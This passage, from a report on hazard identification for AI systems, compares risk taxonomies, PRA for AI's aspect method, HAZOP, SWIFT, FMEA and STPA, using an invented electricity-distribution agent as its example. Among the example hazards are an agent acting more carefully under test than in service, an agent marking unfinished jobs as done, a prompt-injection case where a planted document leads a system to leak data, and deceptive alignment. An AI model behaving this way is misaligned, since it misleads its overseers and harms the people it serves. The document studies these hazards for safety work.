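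The same heading is useful on a smaller scale. In a storm that crosses several regions, every distributor's agent might try to book the same contract crews and reserve the same transformers. Each agent would be doing its job well, but a hospital in the worst-hit region could be left waiting for transformers that sat unused in three other warehouses. A team that looked for faults only in its own agent would probably miss this risk.

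### What exhaustiveness guarantees

A taxonomy is exhaustive if every hazard within its scope belongs under at least one heading, and exclusive if none belongs under more than one. A taxonomy with both properties is a partition, and any yes-or-no question produces one. Critch and Russell give a deliberately useless example that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is prime. They accept that being exhaustive does not make a taxonomy useful, and they judge a taxonomy by whether it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

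Because TASRA is exhaustive, any hazard will have a place in it once somebody has described the hazard. The outdated line status could go under "worse than expected" if its scale were larger, but so could every other honest mistake by a developer who had hoped to do good. Reading that category's name wouldn't lead anyone to check a database. The distributor could also divide all its hazards into "old data" and "everything else". That partition is as exhaustive as TASRA, and the distributor could use it to find the storm hazard quickly, but it wouldn't help with finding any other hazard.

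Even the guarantee depends on clear answers to TASRA's questions. One company trained the model used in the distributor's agent, a second built the agent, and the distributor connected it to the network data. Two sensible assessors could disagree about whether a unified group created this technology, and so file the same hazard under different types. TASRA also covers only harm to society, which excludes the death of one line worker.

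The MIT repository's Causal Taxonomy covers every risk because each of its three questions has a third answer, "Other". Slattery and colleagues had to use that answer for the cause of 21% of the risks they coded. For cause, "Other" includes both unclear cases and harm that humans and AI systems bring about jointly. The storm accident belongs there because it requires a late update, a wrong work order and a skipped test, but nobody would think of it from reading the word "Other".

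Researchers can check a taxonomy for missing headings by labeling risks without it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) uses ten fixed categories to classify the AI risks in companies' annual reports. The researchers also had a model label 100 risk mentions in its own words. The model labeled 96 of them, producing 107 labels, many nearly identical. None pointed to a missing category, although four of the ten categories never came up, so the test provides little evidence about those four. The method takes little effort and is worth copying, but it checks the headings only against risks that companies chose to disclose.

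### Detail, overlap and fit

More headings give a team more prompts but also more work. At five minutes a heading, a team would need 45 minutes for the nine harm types of Abercrombie and colleagues, two hours for the MIT repository's 24 subdomains and about 26 hours for AIR 2024's 314 categories. Going through all 1,725 entries in the MIT repository would take 18 working days, and the team would probably stop thinking carefully by the second day. A taxonomy with several levels allows a compromise. The team can consider all 45 headings on AIR 2024's third level and go down to the fourth only where the subject is clearly relevant to the agent.

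Overlapping headings make incident counts hard to compare, because one company may file an incident under misinformation while another files it under misuse. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that even reasonable parties classify the same incident differently. When a team is searching for hazards, overlap does little harm and may help, because the team has two chances to notice a hazard that belongs under two headings. Abercrombie and colleagues allow overlap on purpose. Their 69 specific harms include both the deterioration of a person's health and damage to public health, and an assessor can record as many harms as they find for one incident. The team only has to merge duplicates before it reports how many hazards it found.

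How well a taxonomy fits the system's use probably matters most. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) observes that taxonomies collect and define risks well but give little or no guidance on which risks matter for a particular use. A false statement in a summary is a nuisance if the source is a film review, but could be expensive if it is a contract. The paper recommends looking for risks separately in the use, its context, the data, the model and the prompts, and asking the people who know each part best. At the distributor, the three colleagues left line workers out of their afternoon meeting, but this approach would include one to talk about the context.

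La Malfa and colleagues built a taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work, with 15 categories and 44 subcategories. They based it on descriptions of 2,078 real job tasks, and the risks it covers include the loss of workers' skills. In a trial, 26 workers found it easier to use than two other taxonomies, and they preferred it to one for generative AI in 64% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The trial measured how easily people could classify risks, but not how many they found.

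### Ten hazards from three taxonomies

Suppose that three teams at the distributor each work through a different taxonomy from the top and stop after ten hazards. One uses the MIT repository's Domain Taxonomy, another the harm types of Abercrombie and colleagues, and another the Causal Taxonomy, starting with causes before deployment. They might produce these lists:

| | Domain Taxonomy | Harm types | Causal Taxonomy |
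|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Richer districts get repairs first | Dispatchers cannot override the schedule | A contractor hides instructions in the training examples |
| 2 | A customer gets an abusive reply | A crew works on a live line recorded as dead | Staff test the agent only on fair-weather data |
| 3 | Faults reported in poor English wait longer | A care home has no power for a week | The agent is more careful in tests than in service |
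| 4 | A stranger learns who uses a home ventilator | Constant call-outs leave crews anxious | A trial run sends real orders to suppliers |
| 5 | A fraudster emails instructions to the agent | The agent blames a named engineer for an outage | A fraudster emails instructions to the agent |
| 6 | Customers get a false time for the power's return | Forty transformers arrive instead of four | The control room updates a line's status late |
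| 7 | An employee tracks someone through customer records | Blind customers get outage warnings they cannot use | The agent marks unfinished jobs as done to meet a target |
| 8 | An attacker learns which substations matter most | A town's water pumps stop | The agent sends every crew to the wrong district |
| 9 | An impostor redirects a supplier's payment | A polling station goes dark on election day | Dispatcher and agent each assume the other checked the line |
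| 10 | Crews skip the voltage test because orders are usually right | A leaking transformer waits weeks for repair | An update during a storm changes how the agent reads status codes |

Only the fraudster's email is on two lists. The accident on the live line appears in some form on all three, but each team has found a different part of it. The team using the harm types reaches the injury almost at once, because "physical" is their second heading, but has not yet worked out how it could happen. The team using the Causal Taxonomy has found the late update. The team using the Domain Taxonomy gets to the accident last, after customers, privacy and fraud, and finds the crew's habit of trusting the agent. If that team stopped at ten, it would have a reason to enforce the voltage test but no reason to print the age of the data on every work order.

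The order of headings matters when time is short, and a team can change it. The distributor should start with physical harm and overreliance, wherever they appear in the published taxonomy. It should also record headings by name rather than number, because the MIT repository's paper and website number two of the misuse subdomains differently.

If the distributor has more time, the best remedy is to combine two taxonomies that classify risks by different criteria. Slattery and colleagues built two because they could not fit broad causes and specific harms into one scheme. Without the "Other" answers, the three causal questions give eight combinations, and crossing these with nine harm types gives 72 pairs, which take about six hours at five minutes each. One pair combines physical harm with an unintended human action after deployment. A team that spends five minutes on how somebody's honest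 mistake could injure a person while the agent is in service has a good chance of thinking of the late update and the live line together.

Combining the Domain Taxonomy with the systemic-risk taxonomy would add less. Both divide risks mainly by area of harm and draw on some of the same literature, including work by Weidinger and colleagues that supplied the starting headings for one and helped set the search terms for the other. A hazard missing from that literature is likely to be missing from both taxonomies. Crossing harms with causes also leaves a gap, because neither set of headings leads the team to consider what the agent can access or how fast it can act.

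## Working through a taxonomy of an AI system's properties, step by step

The aspect taxonomy of Wisakanto and colleagues has headings for properties of an AI system, including what it can access and how fast it can act. The taxonomy is part of their probabilistic risk assessment for AI, in which an assessor starts from a property of a system, writes a scenario, and then estimates its severity and likelihood. They call the first stage aspect-oriented hazard analysis. Assessors sample hazards under each heading because Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm. The method deliberately covers the whole range of threats roughly rather than a few precisely.

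### Four categories and five levels

The four categories are a system's capabilities, including any its developers did not intend; domain knowledge, such as expertise in software vulnerabilities or human psychology; affordances, which cover the system's inputs, settings and surroundings; and the impact domains where harm occurs. The method calls entries in the first three categories source aspects, because a chain of events can start there. It calls impact domains terminal aspects, because the chain ends there.

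| Category | Groups | Aspects | Examples of aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 5 | 32 | Autonomy; Cognitive Offloading |
| Domain knowledge | 1 | 5 | Public Security & Critical Systems |
| Affordances | 1 | 6 | Access Control; Speed & Scale |
| Impact domains | 3 | 18 | Bodily Structure; Ecosystem Processes & Life Cycles |
| Total | 10 | 61 | |

The taxonomy has two more levels below the 61 aspects, hazard clusters and individual hazards, which Wisakanto's group deliberately leaves open. The entries at these levels are examples, and assessors have to add hazards that fit their own system. They can take ideas from incident databases, experts, or catalogues in other fields. For example, from "phishing" in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, an assessor might derive the hazard of an AI system that writes a tailored fraudulent email to each victim. The group also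 uses "hazard" more loosely than ISO/IEC does. It counts an AI-induced failure of the power grid as a hazard, while ISO/IEC would call it an event.

The upper levels are top-down, like TASRA. The designers considered what any system needs in order to perceive, process and act on its surroundings. Headings can overlap.

More than half of the aspects are capabilities, however, while everything about access, tools and speed falls into one group of six, "Operational Affordance". This matters for the electricity distributor, whose agent is dangerous mainly because of what it is connected to. A team that examined only the ten groups would consider all of those connections under that single heading. The distributor would do better to examine the six affordances one by one and go through the eight kinds of reasoning more quickly.

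### Raising one aspect at a time

A threat often stays harmless because something is missing. For example, a fraudster may know which work order to forge but have no way to send it. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor looks for these missing pieces by imagining one aspect of the system at the highest level it could plausibly reach, holding all the others fixed, and working out what harm becomes possible. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* describes this as finding where an aspect could "unbottle" a threat.

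The assessor also looks for the level at which the new harm appears. Suppose the distributor's agent issues thirty orders an hour, and a dispatcher who must approve each one needs a minute to read it, so the dispatcher can keep up. At the plausible maximum of Speed & Scale, the agent reissues a whole storm schedule of 300 orders in a minute. Reading them would take five hours, so the dispatcher approves them all at once. The approval step stops working at a much lower rate, about sixty orders an hour. The distributor could cap the agent at that rate or hire a second dispatcher.

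The plausible maximum depends on what the assessment covers. In the workbook, a spreadsheet that guides them through the method, assessors record whether they are examining a single build, a family of versions or a whole product line including future models. If the distributor's assessment includes next year's upgrade, and the upgrade could operate remote switches, the maximum for Tool Accessibility is far higher than for the current system alone.

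The workbook provides scales from 1 to 9 for capabilities and domain knowledge. On the World Model Richness scale, a system at level 3 accurately predicts the direct consequences of its own outputs, and one at level 5 also explores alternatives and long-term effects. An assessor could test an agent for either level. The upper end of the scale is much less useful. Level 8 extends the model into "abstract, transcendent or alternate planes of existence", and it is hard to imagine a test for that.

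Impact domains need a slightly different exercise. The assessor keeps the system at its maximum plausible capability and considers how people or institutions might become more vulnerable to it. For the Bodily Structure domain, the distributor might consider a crew at the end of a sixteen-hour shift.

Changing one property at a time makes the exercise manageable but is unrealistic, because a new model usually improves in several ways at once, such as reasoning better, working faster and using more tools. Bottleneck analysis can show which property makes a harm possible, but the team also needs to look at combinations of properties.

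### Hazards from success and from failure

Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors look for two kinds of hazard under each heading. An incompetence hazard is a failure at something people want the system to do, as when the agent tells a crew that a live line is dead. Competence hazards arise when the system succeeds at something people don't want. For example, if the distributor tells its agent to restore power to as many customers as possible per hour, then in every storm a very good agent will send every crew to the suburbs and leave a remote care home until last. The agent has not malfunctioned and would get full marks on a test of its accuracy.

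According to the paper, competence hazards are likely to cause the larger harms and are harder to find because standard tests measure failures against a specification. The first claim is plausible for a model that could help somebody build a weapon, but less obvious for a repair scheduler, whose worst accidents could easily come from plain mistakes.

Some hazards come from a combination of properties. The agent may write clear, confident orders based on an old database. A clumsy order might prompt the crew to phone the control room to check, but a well-written one gives them less reason to. An assessor who examined writing quality and data quality separately could rate the writing as a strength and miss that it makes data errors less likely to be caught.

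To prompt ideas, the workbook gives competence and incompetence examples for each group of aspects at six levels of severity. Under Reasoning, a competence example at the lowest level is a new scam that steals about $20 million. An incompetence example two levels up is a flawed causal model that leads to disastrous decisions at a nuclear plant. The examples show assessors what each level means, although the workbook warns that people may anchor on them.

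### Pairs of aspects

Some risks appear only when two aspects of a system combine. In the interaction analysis, assessors consider whether a pair of aspects would create a new way for harm to occur, amplify a known risk or change its nature.

The work grows quickly with the number of aspects, because *n* aspects form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Each aspect can pair with *n* − 1 others, and *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice.

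| Aspects examined | Pairs | Time at five minutes a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (all the groups) | 45 | Just under 4 hours |
| 20 | 190 | 2 working days |
| 50 | 1,225 | 13 working days |
| 61 (all the aspects) | 1,830 | 19 working days |

Examining every set of three aspects is impractical, since 61 aspects form 35,990 of them. Wisakanto's group advises assessors to collect known and imagined threats instead. In their example, logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system could together allow an attack that no two of them would allow.

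A team could save time by pairing the ten groups instead of individual aspects, but it would then skip pairs within a group. For example, Access Control and Speed & Scale are both operational affordances, so a team that paired only groups could fail to consider an intruder who sends 300 false orders in a minute. Pairing only the aspects that looked dangerous on their own would also save time, but it would leave out the pairs in which each aspect seems harmless alone, and the analysis is meant to examine those pairs.

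A better way to reduce the work is to narrow the scope first. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) has assessors fix the application and how much of the system to examine before they go through all categories and subcategories of its operating conditions and consider every hazard from their interaction. The distributor, for instance, could set aside physical actuation and record as the reason that its agent moves nothing.

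### Tracing forward and backward

The assessor now has an idea such as "orders go out faster than anyone can read them", and turns it into a scenario by writing out a risk pathway with six elements: a source aspect, the hazard next to it, the intermediate steps, the ways the risk spreads or grows between steps, the last hazard before the harm, and the terminal aspect.

Forward tracing starts from a property of the system. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system that adds outside documents to its knowledge base, which falls under the capability Autonomous Data Management. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The system stores it, retrieves it during a later query, and forwards confidential data to a stranger. An event tree helps because the assessor can branch at each step.

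Backward tracing starts from a harm and looks for everything that could produce it. Suppose a line worker has touched a live conductor. Either the order was wrong or something energised the line after the order went out. The order could be wrong because the database was out of date, but the line could also be live because a household generator was feeding power into it. The database would then correctly show that the control room had switched the line off, so printing the age of the data on every order would not help. Backward tracing can also lead outside the AI system, to the sixteen-hour shift that made the crew skip its test.

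A fishbone diagram shows a harm as the fish's head and its possible causes as the bones. Ziosi and colleagues cite a caution from Koessler and Schuett that these diagrams are poorly suited to risks with non-linear interactions, such as competition between companies.

The workbook lists 26 "propagation operators" that describe how risks spread. Accrual, for instance, describes a small yearly chance adding up over time. A fatal accident with a 2% chance each year has about a 33% chance of happening at least once in twenty years (1 − 0.98²⁰). Correlation describes many copies or runs of a system making the same mistake. Assessors can apply an operator to an existing pathway to generate a new one, so the operators work rather like guide words.

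### Bands for severity and likelihood

Nobody has accident statistics for most of these pathways, so the method uses broad bands instead of exact figures. It has six Harm Severity Levels. The table gives the number of deaths at which each level begins, though assessors can also use money, jobs, environmental damage and other measures.

| Level | Name | Deaths | An example of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
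| HSL-1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2 | Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| HSL-3 | Severe | 700 or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| HSL-4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| HSL-5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| HSL-6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The boundaries are rounded products of consecutive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21. Before rounding, the first band ends at 21, the second at 21 × 34 = 714, and the third at 21 × 34 × 55 = 39,270. Each band is proportionally wider than the one below it. HSL-1 spans a factor of about 20, and HSL-5 spans a factor of about 140. This progression was chosen because AI's effects can cascade through society to very different scales, and the starting number was chosen to give practical bands.

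The Likelihood Levels run from LL-8, for a chance better than 1 in 10, down to LL-1, which ends at 1 in 100 million. Each level covers a factor of ten, and LL-0 is for the practically impossible. A level always refers to a harm of a given severity within a stated period, such as one year. Assessors estimate it by breaking the scenario into steps and multiplying:

P(scenario) = P(first step) × P(second step, given the first) × P(harm, given both)

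Test results can support individual steps. For example, if red-teamers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor can use that figure as partial evidence after considering how closely the test resembled real use.

### Three scenarios for the distributor's agent

All the figures in these scenarios are invented, as are the scenarios themselves, and the period is one year.

The first begins with Speed & Scale and works forward. A software update swaps the codes for two districts. During a storm, the agent reissues 300 orders, the dispatcher approves them as a batch, and most crews drive to the wrong side of the region. By the time someone notices, fallen trees have blocked the roads back, and 200,000 customers wait half a day longer for power. At $150 per customer for spoiled food and lost business, the damage is $30 million, which falls in HSL-1, the level that starts at $10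 million. Storms this large come every other year, the codes are wrong during 1 in 50 of them, and the mistake lasts for hours in 1 in 4 of those cases. Multiplying these gives a likelihood of 1 in 400 per year, or LL-6.

The second begins with Bodily Structure and works backward from a worker's death to the late database update. The agent issues 2,000 storm orders a year, and 1 in 500 describes a re-energised line as dead, which gives four dangerous orders a year. Crews skip the voltage test 1 time in 100, and half of the skipped tests on live lines lead to a death. The expected number of deaths is 4 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.02 a year, or a chance of roughly 1 in 50. One death is rated HSL-1, and a 1 in 50 chance is rated LL-7.

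The third is an interaction between Speed & Scale and Cognitive Offloading (people leaving their thinking to a system). Because the agent handles whole storms so quickly, the distributor cuts its dispatchers from twelve to three, and those three no longer plan repairs by hand. Then the worst storm in ten years knocks out the agent's connection. As a result, 250,000 homes go without heating for four extra winter days, and more than twenty people die from cold, failed medical equipment and generator fumes. This is HSL-2. The harm depends on both aspects, because practised dispatchers could have taken over from a fast agent, and the company could not have cut nine jobs with a slow one. The storm has a 1 in 10 chance each year, the agent goes down in 1 such storm out of 5, and the backlog is this deadly in 1 case out of 5, which gives 1 in 250, or LL-6.

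| | Wrong district | Live line | Nobody left to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the tracing starts | Speed & Scale | Bodily Structure | Speed & Scale with Cognitive Offloading |
| Hazard near the source | Orders outpace the dispatcher | The agent reads late data | Dispatchers lose practice |
| How the risk spreads | Correlation: one error in 300 orders | Compounding: harmful only if the crew also skips its test | Entrainment: the company reorganises around the agent |
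| Last hazard before the harm | Crews stuck in the wrong district | A worker at a live conductor | Homes without heating |
| Bands | HSL-1, LL-6 | HSL-1, LL-7 | HSL-2, LL-6 |
| Risk level (0 to 9) | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The third estimate depends heavily on how the steps are related. Suppose the agent's connection normally fails on 1 day in 50. An assessor who used that figure would get a likelihood of 1 in 2,500 (LL-5) and a risk level of 3. But a storm that brings down power lines also brings down communication lines, so the right figure is the chance of failure during such a storm. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current quantitative models treat their parameters as independent and that this is rarely justified.

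In the second scenario, a similar correction does not change the score. If exhausted crews skip the test 1 time in 10, the chance of a death within the year rises from about 2% to 18%, and the likelihood rises from LL-7 to LL-8. The workbook assigns risk level 4 to both. With bands, assessors don't have to argue over small differences, but here the score also fails to reflect a ninefold increase in the chance of a death.

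The scale was clearly designed for societal disasters. A single death falls in its lowest level, described as "marginal but non-trivial", and no level covers a wrong bill or one customer's leaked address. The distributor would need to add finer levels at the bottom or keep a separate list for smaller harms.

### Why the report card keeps the highest level

The workbook looks up each pair of bands in a fixed matrix and then produces a report card. For each of the ten groups, the card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios, with separate columns for single aspects and for interactions.

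Averaging the scores would make a group look safer when the team added trivial scenarios to it. Suppose the live line scores 4 and is the only scenario under Individual, the group that contains Bodily Structure. If the team adds nine trivial scenarios that score 0, the average falls to 0.4 and the highest level stays at 4, although the line worker is in as much danger as before.

Taking the maximum also has a drawback. The maximum can only stay the same or rise as a team adds scenarios, so a thorough team will tend to report higher risk than a lazy one. One careless overestimate can also set the level for a whole group. When several people take part, the method favors high estimates even more. They first estimate independently, then compare their reasoning where they differ widely, and the highest remaining estimate goes on the card. Wisakanto and colleagues do this to avoid underestimating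 risks, which is reasonable for catastrophes, but a regulator shouldn't use the card alone to compare two companies. A second output, the Tallied Risk Matrix, counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so it would at least show if one company had written 12 scenarios and the other 200.

### How deep to go and when to stop

Assessors choose one of eleven protocols before they start. The shallowest cover only the groups or a selected part of the taxonomy, while the deepest cover individual aspects, interactions and propagation operators. For a standard assessment, PRA for AI recommends AML-120, a middle option in which a team scores the ten groups while considering the aspects within each, and then examines interactions. The report card records the protocol so that readers can tell how thorough the assessment was.

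The protocol specifies which headings a team must examine, but Wisakanto and colleagues let the assessor decide how long to spend on each, since the right amount of time depends on the aspect, the context and the available information. Before moving on, the assessor must write down why the search under that heading was sufficient. The protocol sets no minimum number of scenarios and no rule such as stopping after three people in a row have nothing to add. Two teams could therefore complete it with very different results, one with a single scenario per group and the other with twenty. Someone who reads the written reasons can then challenge the first team's decision to stop.

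Assessors using this method also judge severity early, because they prioritise the pathways that seem most severe, guided partly by the literature and by prominent threat models. This saves time, but it could bring back the familiar risks the taxonomy was meant to get beyond. Assessors also estimate each scenario's severity and likelihood before moving to the next aspect, whereas NOPSEMA, the Australian offshore regulator, advises keeping identification and estimation separate. The distributor could use the method and still follow NOPSEMA's advice by first listing every hazard under all the headings, in a line or two each, and filling in the severity and likelihood bands on another day.

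### Limits and later use

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Different assessors may not reach the same estimates, and nobody can properly validate an estimate for an event that has never happened. The deeper protocols need a lot of time and many kinds of expertise. Outsiders may lack access to a model's design or test data, and assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously distort the results. The method also can't guarantee that it covers risks nobody has conceived of. In their comparison of assessment methods, they rate probabilistic risk assessment high for covering threats to society but low for enforcing objectivity. The low rating is easier to accept, because it goes against their interest and so much of the method depends on judgement.

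The method has developed slowly since its release. PRA for AI published the first version of the workbook in October 2024 and an update that November. It expected to add hazard clusters in June 2025, but in August its website still offered the November version. The site listed the clusters, the individual hazards and a detailed case study of a foundation model as upcoming. PRA for AI displays only the top three levels of the taxonomy online.

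Wisakanto also co-wrote two reviews in 2026. In April, Ziosi and colleagues presented aspect-oriented analysis as one proposed adaptation of older techniques, and in September, Jackson and colleagues called the wider framework "robust and defensible". Neither review's description of the method includes results from a completed assessment. Even one published assessment of a real system could show how many scenarios a team writes under each heading, how long the work takes and how many of the hazards the team already knew about.

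## Searching with guide words, failure modes and control diagrams

An assessor can also search for hazards using a system's design: what it does, what parts it has, and who or what gives orders to whom. Engineers in other industries have four established methods for this, each of which starts from a description of a particular system. The distributor can write one because it knows what its agent reads, whom the agent instructs and who approves the agent's orders.

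| Method | Input | What the team considers | Output | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | Each function and its intended result | Each guide word applied to each function | A log of deviations, causes and consequences | Harm from a function that works as intended |
| SWIFT (structured what-if technique) | An outline of the process and a set of prompts | "What if" questions at each step | A list of risks, often ranked | Details inside a step |
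| FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) | A list of parts or steps | How each one could fail | A table of failures, causes and effects, often scored | Harm without a failed part |
| STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) | Losses to prevent and a diagram of who controls what | How each command could be unsafe | Unsafe commands, the scenarios behind them and safety requirements | Physical closeness and informal influence |

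### Guide words applied to a work order

A HAZOP team first writes down what a function should achieve. It then lists the function's attributes, such as content, recipient and timing, and pairs them with guide words. Risky Thinking's *Guide Words* explains how to do this for any activity, not just the industrial processes HAZOP was designed for. "No" negates the intention completely, while "more" and "less" change a quantity. The team drops pairs that make no sense and looks for the causes and consequences of the rest.

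When the distributor's agent issues work orders, the intended result might be that, for each fault, one qualified crew gets one order with the right line, its current status and the work to do. The following log is an invented example of what a HAZOP of this function could produce.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A fault gets no order | A caller reports a fallen line as "a rope in the road" | A passer-by touches it |
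| More | Two crews get the same job | Two customers report one fault | One crew reports the job finished, and the control room re-energises the line under the other |
| Less | One worker gets a job that needs two | The agent plans around a staff shortage | Nobody is there to help after a shock |
| As well as | The order includes a customer's medical details | The agent copies a whole complaint into the notes | A contractor learns who is ill at home |
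| Part of | The order omits a second circuit on the same pole | The database lists the circuits separately | A worker leans against the live one |
| Reverse | The crew is to remove the safety earths instead of fitting them | The agent reuses an old order | The crew has no protection if the line becomes live |
| Other than | Tree cutters get an electrical job | Two contractors have similar names | Untrained people handle conductors |
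| Early | The order arrives before the control room has switched the line off | The agent assumes that switching takes ten minutes | A crew works on a live line |
| Late | The line status is forty minutes old | The database update is slow | A crew works on a live line |

At five minutes a row, this takes 45 minutes, and a system with twenty such functions would take 15 hours. The team gets a lot of detail, but every row describes a departure from what the distributor wanted. The team can therefore easily miss the remote care home that waits until last, because the agent is restoring customers as fast as the distributor asked.

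*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts the guide words to the review of safety decisions. In one exercise, a decision-maker has 90 minutes, without automated help, to apply the words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". The aim is to find unrecorded reasons why a safety claim might fail. At the distributor, "assumed" would be a good word for the claim that crews always test the line first.

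### "What if" questions and failing parts

SWIFT is a quicker alternative to HAZOP that also began in the chemical industry. According to ASEMS's *SWIFT*, guidance published for the UK Ministry of Defence, it combines checklists with brainstorming and looks at systems as a whole, whereas a HAZOP team examines them item by item. A SWIFT team draws its questions from sources such as checklists, past incidents and standards.

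*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a session at a London service for patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer worked through a diagram of the service's tasks. At the step "Obtain patient list", the facilitators asked what would happen if nobody obtained the list, then followed up on the effects. After two hours the group had a list of risks and chose the three it considered most important.

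The distributor's team could ask, "What if the agent issued no orders for an hour?" They would quickly think of a supplier outage, an expired password and a dispatcher who has gone home. Because the question is about the whole step, they would be less likely to think of the second circuit on the pole.

FMEA is slower. A healthcare version that Potts and colleagues ran with five other people from the same professions, using the same diagram, took six hours including lunch. This group rated each failure for likelihood and severity and used a decision tree to select the serious ones for further analysis. Each group found hazards that the other missed.

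*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sets out three steps for FMEA: list the functions of a component or the steps of a process, work out how each can go wrong, and identify the cause and impact of each failure. The paper relied on public reports of past incidents and notes that this kept it from examining specific components. An outsider attempting an FMEA of a commercial AI system would have the same difficulty.

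Many teams then score the failures. Public Health Wales' *failure modes and effects analysis toolkit* multiplies three ratings:

priority = likelihood of occurrence × likelihood of detection × severity

The detection rating is usually higher when a failure is harder to notice. On ten-point scales, the distributor might give outdated line status 4 × 8 × 10 = 320 and a missing spare part 8 × 2 × 3 = 48. The scores help the team decide what to fix first, but they don't add hazards to the list. They can also be misleading, because a failure that is very rare, easy to notice and deadly would score only 1 × 2 × 10 = 20, less than the missing spare part. The team should therefore check the severity ratings separately.

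FMEA suits the database, the messaging link and the dispatcher's screen because an engineer can name the ways each can fail. It suits the language model less well because nobody can list the model's working parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) instead treats a model's whole alignment mechanism (the training meant to make it behave as intended) as one component. It gives "Deceptive alignment occurs" as an example failure mode, meaning that the model only appears to share its developers' aims. An analyst must already know about this hazard to list it, so here FMEA organises a known hazard rather than finding a new one.

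*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) offers a more practical version called AI-FMEA. It covers failures that start in data, models, tools, people, organisations, attacks and governance, and adds failures of planning and action for agents. One of its tool failures is a timeout. If the agent's query to the network database timed out, the agent might reuse the last answer it received, and an engineer can easily test for that. But AI-FMEA supplies so many failure modes in advance that it works partly as a checklist.

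### STPA's different definition of a hazard

STPA starts from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, which can happen even when every part works. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. It must also be a state the designers want to prevent and have some control over. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not.

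A live line is a hazard under the ISO/IEC definition but not in STPA, because the distributor's lines are supposed to be live. The STPA hazard is that an unprotected worker is within reach of a live conductor. Outdated network data is a possible cause of a hazard in STPA, not a hazard itself.

The difference matters when people compare how many hazards various methods find. Leveson and Thomas advise STPA teams to list only about seven to ten hazards. Most of an STPA team's findings are in its lists of unsafe commands and their causes, so a team with eight hazards may have done far more work than one with eighty.

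The analysis has four steps:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws a control structure, a diagram with commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward arrows.
3. It examines each command, or "control action", for ways it could lead to a hazard.
4. It looks for scenarios that explain why someone would give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might not be carried out.

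For the distributor, the losses might be death or injury, and a long power cut for people who depend on electricity. The hazards are then H1, an unprotected worker within reach of a live conductor, and H2, a customer whose medical equipment has no power after its battery runs out.

In the control structure, control-room engineers switch lines on and off. The agent orders crews to work, subject to the dispatcher's approval. Crews report back to the agent, and the control room checks the agent's list of open orders before it re-energises a line. An order therefore works as a continuing permission, so the question of duration, which applies only to commands that last for some time, applies to it.

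| How the order is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Scenario behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent issues no order for a broken line to a home with a ventilator | H2 | The fault has also cut off the customer's phone |
| Given | The agent orders work on a live line | H1 | The database shows an old status |
| Wrong time or sequence | The agent orders work before the control room has switched the line off | H1 | The agent treats a request to switch as confirmation |
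| Stopped too soon | The agent closes an order while the crew is still on the pole | H1 | The agent closes orders when the planned time runs out, and the control room sees nothing open |
| Lasts too long | The order stays in force after the control room has cancelled the work | H1 | The crew is out of radio range, and the agent does not wait for a reply |

Both tables include a missing order, an order sent too early and outdated line status. Only the STPA table has the order that closes too soon and the cancellation that never reaches the crew. The HAZOP team missed these because it treated an order as a single message. It could have found the early closure by listing "duration" as an attribute and pairing it with "less".

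Only the HAZOP table has the customer's medical details, because the STPA team left privacy off its list of losses. Leveson and Thomas advise that if a team finds an important unsafe command with no matching hazard, it should consider adding the hazard, but the team has to notice the command first. The second circuit on the pole also appears only in the HAZOP table. The *Handbook* acknowledges that control structures do not usually capture how close things are to each other or how fire spreads, both of which can kill people on a power network. The duplicate order, the lone worker, the reversed instruction and the tree cutters are missing from the STPA table too, although a team could have found them all by spending longer on the row for orders that are given. Because the tables are invented, they can illustrate how each method directs attention but cannot show which finds more.

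Leveson and Thomas call their types of unsafe control action "provably complete", counting stopping too soon and continuing too long as one type. As with the categories in TASRA, every case fits somewhere, but a team still has to think of the cases itself, such as the crew on the pole under "stopped too soon".

STPA is also a worst-case analysis by design. The team records an unsafe command even if a safeguard should prevent the harm, because the safeguard may fail. The team therefore records the order for work on a live line even though the crew tests for voltage.

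### Applications to AI systems

The most detailed application to AI comes from Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, who adapted STPA and called the result PHASE. They tried it on three systems:

| System | Type of AI | Sources of information |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, Netherlands | Linear regression | One meeting with the developer and data scientist, and a published paper |
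| Automatic insulin dosing, Canada | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
| Image generation for video storyboards | Text-to-image models | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

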